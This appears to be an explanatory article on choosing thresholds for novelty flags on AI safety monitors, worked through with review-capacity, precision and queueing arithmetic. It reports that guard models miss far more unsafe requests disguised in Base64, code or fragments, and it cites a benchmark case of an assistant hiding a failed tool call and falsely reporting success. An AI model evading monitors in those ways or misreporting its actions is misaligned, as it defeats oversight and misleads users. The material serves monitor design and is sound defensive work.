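# Setting the threshold of a novelty detector when human review is limited and true anomalies are rare

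## What a novelty flag on an AI monitor does

Companies that run large language models often use a monitor, a second program that checks what users send and what the model answers, and labels it safe or unsafe. Some monitors are guard models, which are classifiers built from a smaller language model. Others are probes, small classifiers that work on the numbers the main model computes internally. Developers train both kinds on labelled examples, and the monitor's verdicts are most reliable on inputs that resemble those examples. A novelty flag marks inputs that don't. Each input gets a novelty score, which measures how far it lies from the monitor's training data, and the flag goes off when the score exceeds a threshold. A person or a stronger check can then review the input.

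The right threshold depends largely on review capacity, because people can read only a small fraction of the conversations a large service handles, and very few of those conversations are both unfamiliar and dangerous. The flag measures less than its name suggests, so planning how to use that capacity requires first understanding what the flag does measure.

### A failed tool call

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from MOOD, its benchmark of misbehaviour missing from a monitor's training data. The training conversations include tool calls, which are commands an assistant sends to outside software. These calls always succeed, and the conversations are labelled "safe". In one test conversation, a user asks for a gym playlist, giving its name and three songs. The assistant calls the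 function that creates playlists. The function returns an error and no playlist is created, but the assistant congratulates the user on the new playlist.

A monitor trained on such data is likely to pass this conversation, because tool calls were always labelled "safe" and no training example had a lower score for ignoring an error message. It may also do so with high confidence, because of how classifiers turn activations (the numbers inside the network) into a verdict. The last step is usually a weighted sum, which a fixed formula converts to a probability. If a positive sum favours "safe", a sum of 2 gives 88%, 4 gives 98%, and 8 gives 99.97%. The sum grows with distance from the boundary between the two labels, regardless of how close the input is to the training examples. A strange input far on the safe side therefore gets a more confident verdict than a familiar one near the boundary.

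Image classifiers show the same fault more clearly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that was trained only on cats and dogs and is then given an image of an airplane. If the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may label it a cat or a dog with high confidence, even though it looks like neither.

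In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested how unfamiliar wording affects a working guard model. They gave LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used guard model, 100 unsafe requests in plain English, and it caught 72% of them. They then disguised the same requests in three ways that they believe were absent from its training. It caught 50% when a template had the model piece the request together from fragments, 20% when the request was surrounded by program code, and 12% when it was converted to a string of letters and digits using Base64, a standard encoding. The test recorded whether the guard model caught each request but not its confidence. Although 100 requests is a small sample, a fall from 72% to 12% is far too large to be chance.

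### From activations to an alarm

A novelty flag is computed from the monitor's activations, which are the lists of numbers each layer of the network produces as it processes a conversation. The flag uses one list, usually from a layer near the end. Feng and colleagues take the final layer's activations at the last token (the last word fragment of the conversation), which their guard model also uses to produce its verdict. Yang and colleagues average the second-to-last layer's activations over all tokens.

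Next comes a distance. Beforehand, developers run a large set of familiar conversations through the monitor and record where the activations fall; which conversations deserve to count as familiar is a decision in its own right. The Mahalanobis distance, a classic measure from statistics, then compares a new conversation $x$ with that cloud of points:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu)}$$

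Here $f(x)$ is the list of activations, $\mu$ is the average list over the familiar conversations, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations over those conversations, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. Multiplying by the inverse, $\Sigma^{-1}$, shrinks deviations in directions where familiar conversations vary a lot and magnifies them where familiar conversations hardly vary.

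An invented example with two numbers shows the effect. Suppose the first number rises when a conversation contains a tool call, and the second rises when the tool reports success. Over the familiar conversations each has an average of 3 and a variance of 1. Because calls always succeeded in training, the two move together, with a correlation of 0.8. For a conversation that deviates from the averages by $a$ and $b$, the formula reduces to

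$$d^2 = \frac{a^2 - 1.6\,ab + b^2}{0.36}$$

A successful call sits at (5, 5), so $a$ and $b$ are both 2, $d^2$ is 1.6/0.36 or 4.44, and the distance is 2.11. The hidden failure, a tool call with no success, sits at (5, 1), so $b$ is −2, $d^2$ is 14.4/0.36 or 40, and the distance is 6.32. Both points are the same straight-line distance from the average, 2.83. The hidden failure scores higher because the combination of values is unusual, though neither a 5 nor a 1 is odd by itself.

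The last step is to compare each distance with the threshold. With a threshold of 4.25, the successful call passes and the failed one raises the flag. If the familiar conversations form a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud (the bell curve in two directions), the share of them beyond a distance $t$ is $e^{-t^2/2}$, or about 0.012% at 4.25. Real monitors have thousands of activations per list, and distances grow roughly with the square root of that number. Feng and colleagues report typical values between 50 and 100, so a raw score of 80 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of ordinary inputs.

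The way the score is fitted affects what the flag picks up. Feng and colleagues fit a single cloud to safe conversations only, so a familiar kind of unsafe request can also score as distant. Yang and colleagues fit one centre for safe prompts and another for unsafe ones, and use the smaller of the two distances, which makes the score a purer measure of novelty.

Other scores, such as perplexity and nearest-neighbour distance, can replace this one. Perplexity is high when a language model trained on familiar conversations assigns low probability to the observed words. Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far an input's activations lie from those of the closest training examples, without fitting a distribution to them.

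The invented example assumes that the monitor computes something like the second number, but it may not. Training a network to separate two labels doesn't reward it for representing anything that doesn't help separate them, and a distance between activations can't reflect information the activations leave out. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' activations overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Feng and colleagues suspect that their own monitors lose information in a similar way. They set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations exceeded it, and a guard model alone then caught 0.6% of the test set that contains the playlist conversation. Adding the Mahalanobis score raised that to only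 2.7%, so the flag rarely worked the way the playlist example illustrates.

### Unusual, unsupported, harmful

Even a perfect novelty score would show only whether an input is unusual. Reviewers also want to know whether the monitor's verdict on that input has any support and whether the input is harmful. Much of the literature on "out-of-distribution" inputs, meaning data unlike the training data, conflates whether an input is unusual with whether the verdict on it has support.

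Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and point out that this set need not match the set of familiar inputs. In their experiment, brightening test photographs by a factor of two reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so the classifier was still right about most of the unfamiliar images. Models can also make errors on familiar inputs, which a novelty flag will not catch.

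They measured that second gap. Because they knew which images were new, they could simulate a perfect novelty detector, one that rejects every new image and accepts every familiar one, and count how many of the classifier's errors it stopped. When the new images showed kinds of object the classifier had no label for, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in the median test. It did worse when the new images were distorted or doctored versions of familiar ones. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, draw on this result when they call novelty "at best, a rough proxy" for model error. They want engineers to run separate checks for unfamiliar data, model failure and operating conditions outside the design.

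The first gap is wider for safety monitors than for those image classifiers. A classifier with labels only for cats and dogs cannot be right about an airplane, but a monitor that chooses between safe and unsafe can label a wholly unfamiliar conversation correctly, by sound generalisation or by luck, because one of its two labels is always correct.

"Unsupported" is a more useful word than "wrong" for a flagged output, because the output can be correct by luck. Guérin and colleagues' test needs the true answer, which in live traffic is available only after someone has reviewed the case. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a check that can run before review, on a system that locates runways for landing aircraft. The check discards an output if the internal features that the output normally depends on are missing, even if the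 image looks valid and the system reports high confidence.

A novelty flag also doesn't show that a text is harmful. Feng and colleagues include a set of safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili, among them a knock-knock joke. The joke is harmless, but it is extremely novel to a monitor trained on English.

| Conversation | Unusual? | Monitor's verdict | Harmful? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
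| The playlist call succeeds and the assistant reports it | No | Safe, correctly | No | Ordinary traffic |
| The call fails and the assistant hides it | Yes | Safe, wrongly | Yes | True anomaly |
| A knock-knock joke in Swahili | Yes | Safe, correctly | No | Benign novelty |
| A dangerous request in Base64 that the monitor catches | Yes | Unsafe, correctly | Yes | Already caught; the flag adds little |
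| A dangerous request in plain English that the monitor passes | No | Safe, wrongly | Yes | Ordinary miss, outside the flag's reach |

A true anomaly is an input unlike the monitor's training data on which the monitor gives a wrong verdict that matters. Benign novelty is an input that is new to the monitor but harmless. Both can score high, and the score alone cannot separate them. Cases in the last row are not rare either, since they include the 28% of plain requests that LlamaGuard let through in Yang and colleagues' test.

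### Counting the errors

A hypothetical service has 10 million conversations a day, of which 10 are true anomalies. Its 20 reviewers each examine 60 conversations a day, for a total of 1,200, or 0.012% of traffic. In this example, the threshold produces exactly 1,200 flags a day, and 5 of them are true anomalies.

| | True anomaly | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the flag | 5 | 1,195 | 1,200 |
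| Does not | 5 | 9,998,795 | 9,998,800 |
| Total | 10 | 9,999,990 | 10,000,000 |

The table gives four rates. The base rate is the share of all traffic that consists of true anomalies, here 10 in 10 million, or one in a million. Recall is the share of true anomalies that the detector flags, here 5 of 10, or 50%. Precision is the share of flags that are true anomalies, here 5 of 1,200, or 0.42%. The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar, harmless inputs that the detector flags, here 1,195 of 9,999,990, or about 0.012%. Lowering the threshold never lowers recall or the false-alarm rate.

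The last of those calculations treats everything in the second column as familiar and harmless, but in practice the column also includes harmless but unfamiliar conversations, such as jokes in Swahili. Developers usually measure the false-alarm rate on familiar traffic, which leaves these conversations out, so a flag can meet its false-alarm target and still send reviewers far more harmless conversations than the target implies.

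### When "false positive" means a miss

Many papers on out-of-distribution detection call familiar data "positive", which reverses the medical convention. A medical test is positive when it finds the disease, so by analogy a flagged anomaly should be a positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines its false positive rate as the probability that an unfamiliar image passes as familiar. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) use the same definitions. In all three, a "false positive" is an anomaly that the detector failed to flag, which is a miss in the terms used here.

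*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) describes a method that caps the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector misses, at 5% for instance, and then keeps human work as low as that cap allows. The title can mislead because it suggests a method for sparing reviewers from false alarms. The paper's score is also reversed, with higher values for more familiar inputs. The same is true of the Mahalanobis score in Li and colleagues, which is the negative of the squared distance.

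The reversal is also inconsistent. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that studies which cite one another switch between the two conventions "without explicit clarification". FPR95, the usual headline figure, can therefore be either the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, or the share of unfamiliar inputs missed when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Feng and colleagues use "false positive" in the medical sense, so their figures need no conversion.

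In papers that call familiar data positive, the true positive rate is one minus the false-alarm rate, and the false positive rate is one minus recall, with recall counted over all unfamiliar inputs and not only the harmful ones. Vishwakarma and colleagues cite false positive rates of 60% to 96% from a standard benchmark, at the customary true positive rate of 95%. Those detectors therefore found between 4% and 40% of the unfamiliar inputs and raised false alarms on 5% of the familiar ones. At the invented service, 5% would be about 500,000 false alarms a day, for a team that can read 1,200.

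## How many flags a review team can absorb

A service that can read 1,200 conversations a day has to start from that number and work back to a threshold. The permitted flag rate is the share of traffic that its reviewers can examine:

$$\text{permitted flag rate} = \frac{\text{reviewers} \times \text{reviews per reviewer per day}}{\text{units of traffic per day}}$$

For the invented service, this rate is 20 × 60 / 10,000,000, or 0.012%, which is about one conversation in 8,300. The threshold should be the score that only 0.012% of conversations exceed. The rate covers every flag, including those for benign novelty.

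A false-alarm rate of 1%, which Feng and colleagues used for their monitors, is too high for this team. At 10 million conversations a day, it produces about 100,000 flags, 83 times what the team can read. Clearing them would take 1,667 reviewers. Each of the existing 20 would have 5,000 flags to read in a seven-hour working day, or about five seconds per flag.

Review teams can usually handle fewer flags than their headcount would allow, because reviewers have other work. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024, published under the EU's Digital Services Act, describes people checking images flagged by classifiers, hearing appeals from users who lost their accounts, and rating the accuracy of the classifiers' output. The shared example assumes that all 1,200 of the invented team's reviews go to novelty flags. If other duties like those in the report took 200 of them, the permitted rate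 would drop to 0.010%.

Traffic can also grow while the team stays the same size. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If traffic at the invented service grew by 50%, it would reach 15 million conversations a day and the permitted rate would fall to 0.008%, even if the monitor and what people ask stayed the same.

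### Published traffic and unpublished review times

Ten million conversations a day is modest for a large AI service. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which summarises an analysis by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. In August 2025, OpenAI put the figure above 3 billion, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news report.

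No official daily message total for 2026 appears to be public, though other measures have risen. OpenAI reported more than 1 billion active users across all its products at the end of July 2026 (CTV News, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*). In spring 2026 it also reported that its APIs, the connections that other companies' software uses, handled more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or more than 21.6 trillion a day. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per request, that would be about 11 billion requests a day for a monitor to check.

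If there are 2.5 billion messages a day, 1,200 daily reviews would cover one message in 2.1 million. Reviewing 0.012% of the messages would take 300,000 reviews a day and 5,000 reviewers. Reviewing the same share of conversations would take 30,000 reviews a day and 500 reviewers, assuming a conversation averages ten messages.

Figures for the review side are much scarcer. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions automated tools and human intervention, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several classifiers running at once on Claude.ai and action against accounts. Neither document gives the size of a review team or the time one review takes. OpenAI's letter explains a "median time to take action", in which "0 Hours" means between 1 and 30 minutes, but the time until the company acts is a poor guide to how long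 a person spent reading. The shared example therefore assumes 20 reviewers doing 60 reviews each per day, which allows seven minutes per conversation in a seven-hour day.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports, between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. According to OpenAI's 2024 report, a moderator checked every image that its classifiers flagged as possible abuse material before the company reported it. If that practice continues, moderators confirm many of the 700 daily reports and also review an unpublished number of flags that they reject. A single category of harm at one company could take up more than half of the invented team's day.

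### The same rate at different decision speeds

The number of false alarms a review team must handle is roughly the false-alarm rate multiplied by the number of decisions the detector makes. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, makes this calculation for industrial plants. The study tests 11 anomaly detectors on sensor readings from a simulated chemical process and a real sodium test loop. A detector that decides once every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a 0.1% rate produces about three false alarms a day and a 1% rate produces about 29. Blakely calls three a day "a small enough load to argue about" and leaves the tolerable number to each site.

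Some detectors in the study score a sliding window of readings instead of each reading. One neural network produces about one score for every 20 that other detectors produce. At the same false-alarm rate, it interrupts the operators about a twentieth as often, so the rate alone doesn't determine their workload.

| What the detector scores | Decisions a day | False alarms a day at 0.1% | False alarms a day at 1% | Rate that 1,200 reviews allow |
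|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant readings, one score per 20 | 144 | 0.14 | 1.4 | No limit |
| Plant readings, every 30 seconds | 2,880 | 2.9 | 29 | 42% |
| Invented service, per conversation | 10 million | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.012% |
| Invented service, per message (ten to a conversation) | 100 million | 100,000 | 1 million | 0.0012% |
| ChatGPT messages, mid-2025 | 2.5 billion | 2.5 million | 25 million | 0.00005% |

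A control room could tolerate a 1% rate, but for the invented service that rate is 83 times too high if the monitor scores whole conversations and 833 times too high if it scores each message. Both rows for the service assume the same traffic and the same people. The permitted rate is ten times lower for messages because the monitor makes ten times as many decisions and the last column counts each flagged message as a separate review.

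### What one review covers

Reviewers may not want to treat each flagged message separately. If four messages in one conversation are flagged, a sensible reviewer reads the conversation once. The review unit is whatever one review covers: a message, a conversation, an agent's task or an account. The permitted flag rate applies to that unit, but the monitor may score something much smaller.

An agent working through a task, for example, may read files, run commands and call other software, and the monitor may score every step. Suppose each step of a harmless task raises a false alarm with probability $p$. If the steps are independent, the chance that none of $n$ steps does so is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one alarm is

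$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) applies this formula to monitors of AI agents. When $p$ is 5%, the chance is 22.6% for 5 steps, 40.1% for 10 and 64.2% for 20.

Steps in one task are rarely independent. An odd file that the agent opens early may stay in its context and raise the score of every later step. Alarms then cluster in the same tasks, and the chance of flagging a task stays close to the per-step rate $p$. If no two alarms ever fell in the same task, the chance for a task of $n$ steps would reach its maximum, $np$. For ten steps at 5%, the chance of flagging the task could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

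Suppose the invented service's 10 million units are agent tasks of 50 steps each, and its developers keep the threshold that worked when each conversation got one score. Each step then has a 0.012% chance of a false alarm. If the steps are independent, 0.6% of tasks raise at least one false alarm. That is about 60,000 flagged tasks a day, 50 times what the team can review.

Dividing the permitted rate by the number of steps repairs this. Each step may exceed the threshold with a probability of 0.012% / 50, or 0.00024%, and because $np$ is a ceiling the total stays within capacity however the steps depend on each other. The toy example with two activations shows what this does to the threshold. There, the share of familiar inputs beyond a distance $t$ was $e^{-t^2/2}$, so a permitted share $p$ requires

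$$t = \sqrt{-2\ln p}$$

With a per-step flag rate of 0.012%, the threshold for a one-step conversation is 4.25. For a 50-step task, the rate drops to 0.00024% per step and the threshold rises to 5.09. A strange step that scores 4.6 would therefore be flagged in the conversation but not in the task. Either threshold would catch the hidden tool failure, which scored 6.32. Real scores often include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, in which case the thresholds would have to be higher to keep the same flag rates.

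If alarms cluster, a threshold of 5.09 is stricter than necessary, and the right value lies between the two. Developers can find it by counting how many ordinary tasks raise at least one alarm at each candidate threshold, which accounts for the clustering without assuming that alarms are independent.

Long tasks offer more chances to catch an attack. If an attack spreads over five steps, and each has an independent 20% chance of raising a flag, the chance of at least one flag is 67%, so it is important to count catches and false alarms in the same unit. Blakely's detection rates, for instance, are the share of disturbed readings that a detector flagged, which Blakely distinguishes from the share of disturbances noticed.

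Most services handle both short and long units. Suppose 9 million of the 10 million are single-step chats and 1 million are 50-step tasks, with independent alarms. The monitor then makes 59 million decisions a day, so a single threshold can flag only 0.002% of them. In the toy example, that threshold is 4.65. Tasks would make up 10% of the traffic but 85% of the flags. With separate thresholds of 4.25 for chats and 5.09 for tasks, both kinds would have the same chance of review, and tasks would account for only 120 of the 1,200 daily flags. A service that expects most of its serious harm to come from agents has good reason to prefer the single threshold, even though it leaves few reviews for chats.

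A larger unit also takes longer to read. At half a minute per step, a 50-step task takes 25 minutes, so a reviewer with seven hours could finish about 17 a day, and the team about 340. For a service that handled only such tasks, the permitted rate would fall from 0.012% to 0.0034% of tasks. Sending reviewers straight to the flagged step would save time, but they may need earlier steps to judge it. For example, a command that deletes a folder can be routine or disastrous depending on what the user asked for 40 steps earlier.

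Reviewing an account can take far longer still. In a February 2026 letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI described an account that its automated system had detected and sent to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed this user, who months later became the prime suspect in a school shooting. If twelve people spent an hour each on such a case, they would use the time of about 100 seven-minute reviews. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and the simple formula leaves out their time. A team that plans with a typical review time instead of the average will overestimate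 its capacity, because a few cases like this pull the average up.

### Bursts and spare capacity

The permitted rate so far is an average over days, but flags come in bursts. A new jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, may spread through a forum overnight. A product launch may bring in a kind of document that is new to the monitor. In the invented week below, the monitor raises an average of exactly 1,200 flags a day, and the team can review 1,200 a day.

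| Day | New flags | Reviews done | Reviews unused | Flags left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 1,500 | 1,200 | 0 | 300 |
| Wednesday | 1,100 | 1,200 | 0 | 200 |
| Thursday | 1,300 | 1,200 | 0 | 300 |
| Friday | 1,100 | 1,200 | 0 | 200 |

The team ends the week 200 flags behind because it could not save Monday's 200 spare reviews for Tuesday. Any capacity left unused on a quiet day is lost, and a team that can review only the average number of daily flags has no extra capacity to make up for it. If daily flags vary randomly around an average of 1,200 with a standard deviation of 300, such a team's expected backlog is about 2,400 flags after 100 days and 4,600 after a year, and it keeps growing.

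Spare capacity stops the growth, and a short calculation shows how much a team needs. Let $B$ be today's backlog, $A$ the day's new flags, $C$ the number of reviews the team can do and $U$ the number that go unused. Tomorrow's backlog is

$$B' = B + A - C + U$$

Reviews go unused only when the queue is empty, so $B'$ and $U$ are never both above zero. Moving $U$ to the left and squaring both sides therefore gives

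$$B'^2 + U^2 = (B + A - C)^2$$

Now take averages over many days. Write $s$ for the spare capacity, meaning $C$ minus the average of $A$, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of $A$. In a queue that has settled down, $B$ and $B'$ have the same average square, which cancels, and the average of $U$ is $s$. If one day's flags don't depend on the backlog, what remains is

$$\text{average backlog} = \frac{\sigma^2 + s^2 - \text{average of } U^2}{2s} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{2s}$$

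The last step holds because the average of $U^2$ is at least $s^2$. The result is Kingman's bound from queueing theory. Halving the spare capacity doubles the limit on the backlog, and doubling the size of the daily swings quadruples it.

With 1,200 reviews a day and a standard deviation of 300, the hypothetical team has these choices. The last column shows how many days the team would need to clear a one-day burst of 2,400 extra flags, calculated as 2,400 divided by the spare reviews per day.

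| Spare reviews a day | Average flags a day | Flag rate | Average backlog, at most | Days to clear a burst of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 0.0120% | No limit | Never |
| 60 (5%) | 1,140 | 0.0114% | 750 | 40 |
| 120 (10%) | 1,080 | 0.0108% | 375 | 20 |
| 240 (20%) | 960 | 0.0096% | 188 | 10 |
| 300 (25%) | 900 | 0.0090% | 150 | 8 |

To keep the average backlog below an eighth of a day's work and recover from such a burst within eight days, a service should leave a quarter of its review capacity free. This lowers its permitted flag rate from 0.012% to 0.009% and raises the threshold in the toy example only from 4.25 to 4.32. The detector loses a little sensitivity, but the team can usually clear its queue. Reviewers can use quiet hours for appeals or accuracy checks, as long as that work can wait when a burst arrives.

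The daily variation in flags matters more than the average. If flags were independent of each other, a mean of 1,200 a day would have a standard deviation of only about 35, and a spare capacity of 2% would hold the average backlog to about 25 flags. The larger figure is plausible because users copy attacks from one another, but a service should measure its own variation. The bound also assumes that a busy day doesn't make the next day more likely to be busy. That assumption fails when a jailbreak circulates for a week, and the time needed to clear a burst is then the safer guide.

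A queue also builds up while the team is off work. Even if 1,200 flags a day arrived at a steady 50 an hour, a team working one eight-hour shift would find 800 waiting each morning. At 150 reviews an hour, with 50 new flags still coming in, it would need the whole shift to catch up. A dangerous conversation flagged just after the team went home would wait at least 16 hours. Spreading the same 20 people over three shifts would shorten that wait without increasing the number of reviews. Some flags will still wait, so the service has to decide in advance whether those conversations continue in the meantime.

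## Why most flags are false when true anomalies are rare

A review team can keep up with its queue and still spend nearly all its time on harmless conversations if precision, the share of flags that are true anomalies, is low. A better detector raises precision, but when only one conversation in a million is a true anomaly, even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms.

### Precision from the base rate

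Bayes' rule gives precision from three numbers: the base rate $b$, the recall $R$ and the false-alarm rate $F$. True anomalies that raise the flag make up a share $bR$ of all traffic. The rest of the traffic is a share $1-b$, and a fraction $F$ of it raises the flag too, if for now all of it counts as familiar and harmless. Precision is therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bR}{bR + F(1-b)}$$

For the hypothetical service, $b$ is one in a million. The table gives the formula's results at three thresholds. The recall values are assumptions. The 20% recall is a more cautious assumption than the 50% used in the earlier count of errors, where the false-alarm rate was nearly the same.

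| False-alarm rate | Assumed recall | True anomalies flagged a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 4.5 | 100,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.012% | 20% | 2 | 1,200 | 1 in 600 |
| 0.00005% | 50% | 5 | 5 | 1 in 2 |

The last row shows the false-alarm rate at which half of all flags would be true. If the detector catches 5 of the 10 true anomalies, it can raise only 5 false alarms among the 9,999,990 other conversations, a rate of about 5 in 10 million. Catching 5 is an optimistic assumption, because a threshold strict enough to cut false alarms 240-fold from the middle row would also lower recall. If recall fell to 5%, keeping half of all flags true would allow only one false alarm every two days.

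Rewriting the formula as odds shows why the numbers are so poor:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{R}{F}$$

The ratio $R/F$ is how many times more likely a true anomaly is to raise a flag than an ordinary conversation is. In the middle row it is about 1,700, but ordinary conversations outnumber true anomalies by a million to one, so most flags are false. Even if the detector caught all 10 true anomalies at the same false-alarm rate, it would raise 1,210 flags, of which one in 121 would be real.

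### An argument from intrusion detection

Computer security researchers encountered this problem long before anyone monitored language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) names it after the common mistake of judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is. The paper's introductory example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

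Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users, whose machines log 1,000,000 audit records (entries that record what users and programs do) a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records belong to an intrusion. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that catches every intrusion has a precision of 66%, and one that catches 70% still has a precision of 58%. The false-alarm rate affects precision much more. With 70% detection, raising it to 1 in 10,000 would cut precision to about 12%.

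He concluded that a useful detector needs a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000. In the published test results he checked, the anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual, had rates at least ten times too high. For the systems that fell short, he estimated that between one alarm in 10 and one in 1,000 would be real. Some detectors that look for known attack patterns came close to the standard, but a novelty detector has no known patterns to match.

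His base rate was 20 times that of the invented service. At that service, a detector that met his standard, with 70% recall, would flag 7 true anomalies and 100 other conversations a day, so about one flag in 15 would be real.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, redid the calculation for a large network. In 2011 the network received 2.5 terabytes of data a day, or about 120 million packets (the small units in which networks send data) an hour. If 0.37% of packets raise a false alarm, which Erbacher treats as typical of recent detectors, there would be about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can check 12 alerts an hour, so each shift would need about 36,900 analysts. Erbacher acknowledges that counting by session instead of by packet reduces the problem, but even with a hundredfold reduction, each shift would need 369 analysts for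 a single detection tool.

Erbacher also found that some researchers use "false-alarm rate" to mean the share of alarms that are false. By that definition, the invented service's rate would be 99.8% at the 0.012% threshold.

### When the flags fit the team's hours

Axelsson's example also shows that review capacity and precision are separate limits. Grouping the records into events of ten gives 100,000 events a day, so his target rate produces about one false alarm a day. A security officer who could handle 100 false alarms a day could let the rate rise to 1 in 1,000. Then only 2 alarms in 102 would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion, and Axelsson expected that "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

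Most flags are false in the invented service too. A false-alarm rate of 0.012% fills its 1,200 daily reviews almost exactly, and the reviewers find two true anomalies among them. Each of the 20 reviewers finds one about every ten working days. At seven minutes a conversation, the team reads for 70 hours to find each one. Even if a detector flagged all 10 of the day's true anomalies, the team would find only one per 120 reviews as long as it filled all 1,200.

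Loosening the threshold makes things worse. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector flags 4.5 true anomalies a day instead of 2, but they are among 100,000 daily flags. If the team read 1,200 of those flags at random each day, it would find one true anomaly about every 18 days.

Precision can also be high while the review queue overflows. Suppose a new attack spreads and 5,000 true anomalies arrive in a day. With 20% recall, the detector flags 1,000 of them in addition to the usual 1,200 false alarms. Precision rises to 45%, but the team has nearly twice as many flags as it can review.

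The arithmetic is more certain than any estimate of how low precision can fall before people stop taking alarms seriously. Axelsson believed that an officer would learn to ignore alarms even if half were real, but he had no experiments from intrusion detection to support this. He relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, and called for more research. People hired to read flagged conversations all day may be more patient than an officer with other duties, though they too would see hundreds of harmless cases for each real one.

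### Familiar false alarms and benign novelty

The false alarms counted so far are familiar conversations that happen to score high, because any large set of scores includes a few extreme values. Conversations that are new but harmless, such as the Swahili joke, also cause false alarms.

Let $N$ be the number of conversations a day, $n$ the share that is benign novelty, and $H$ the fraction of that benign novelty that raises the flag. The expected number of flags is then

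$$\text{flags} = N\,\bigl[\,bR + nH + (1-b-n)F\,\bigr]$$

The terms in the sum stand for true anomalies, benign novelty and familiar inputs. The sum leaves out strange requests that the monitor already catches, which would add some more flags. Suppose 0.1% of the invented service's traffic is benign novelty and half of it is flagged. That adds 5,000 flags a day, more than four times what the team can read. With about 1,200 familiar false alarms and 2 true anomalies, the total is about 6,200, and precision falls from one in 600 to one in 3,100.

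Axelsson suspected that false alarms of this second kind were missing from a large evaluation of intrusion detectors sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA. When the testers introduced unknown attacks, detection rates fell sharply but false alarms did not rise. He conjectured that false alarms did not rise because the attacks changed while the harmless background traffic stayed the same, so the test never put the detectors in a "novel, but benign" situation. He couldn't check this because US export restrictions prevented him from getting the data.

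Raising the threshold to reduce the 6,200 flags would remove a much larger share of the familiar false alarms than of the benign novelty. At a threshold of 4.25 in the toy example with two activations, the familiar inputs that are flagged lie far out in the tail of their distribution, where scores become rarer very quickly, so a small increase removes many of them. Benign novel inputs have their own spread of scores, and 4.25 falls in the middle of it, so the same increase removes only a modest share.

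Suppose the benign novelty's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 4.25 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also, generously, that true anomalies' scores have the same spread, so that recall is 50% at the starting threshold.

| Threshold | Familiar false alarms a day | Benign novelty flagged a day | True anomalies flagged a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 | 1,195 | 5,000 | 5.0 | 1 in 1,240 |
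| 5.00 | 37 | 2,266 | 2.3 | 1 in 1,020 |
| 5.39 | 5 | 1,271 | 1.3 | 1 in 1,005 |
| 6.00 | 0.2 | 401 | 0.4 | 1 in 1,001 |

Raising the threshold from 4.25 to 5 removes 97% of the false alarms on familiar traffic but only 55% of those on benign novelty. At 5.39, about one flag in 1,000 is real, because benign novelty makes up nearly the whole queue. This is despite a false-alarm rate on familiar traffic of about 5 in 10 million, which seemed to be the rate needed for half of all flags to be real.

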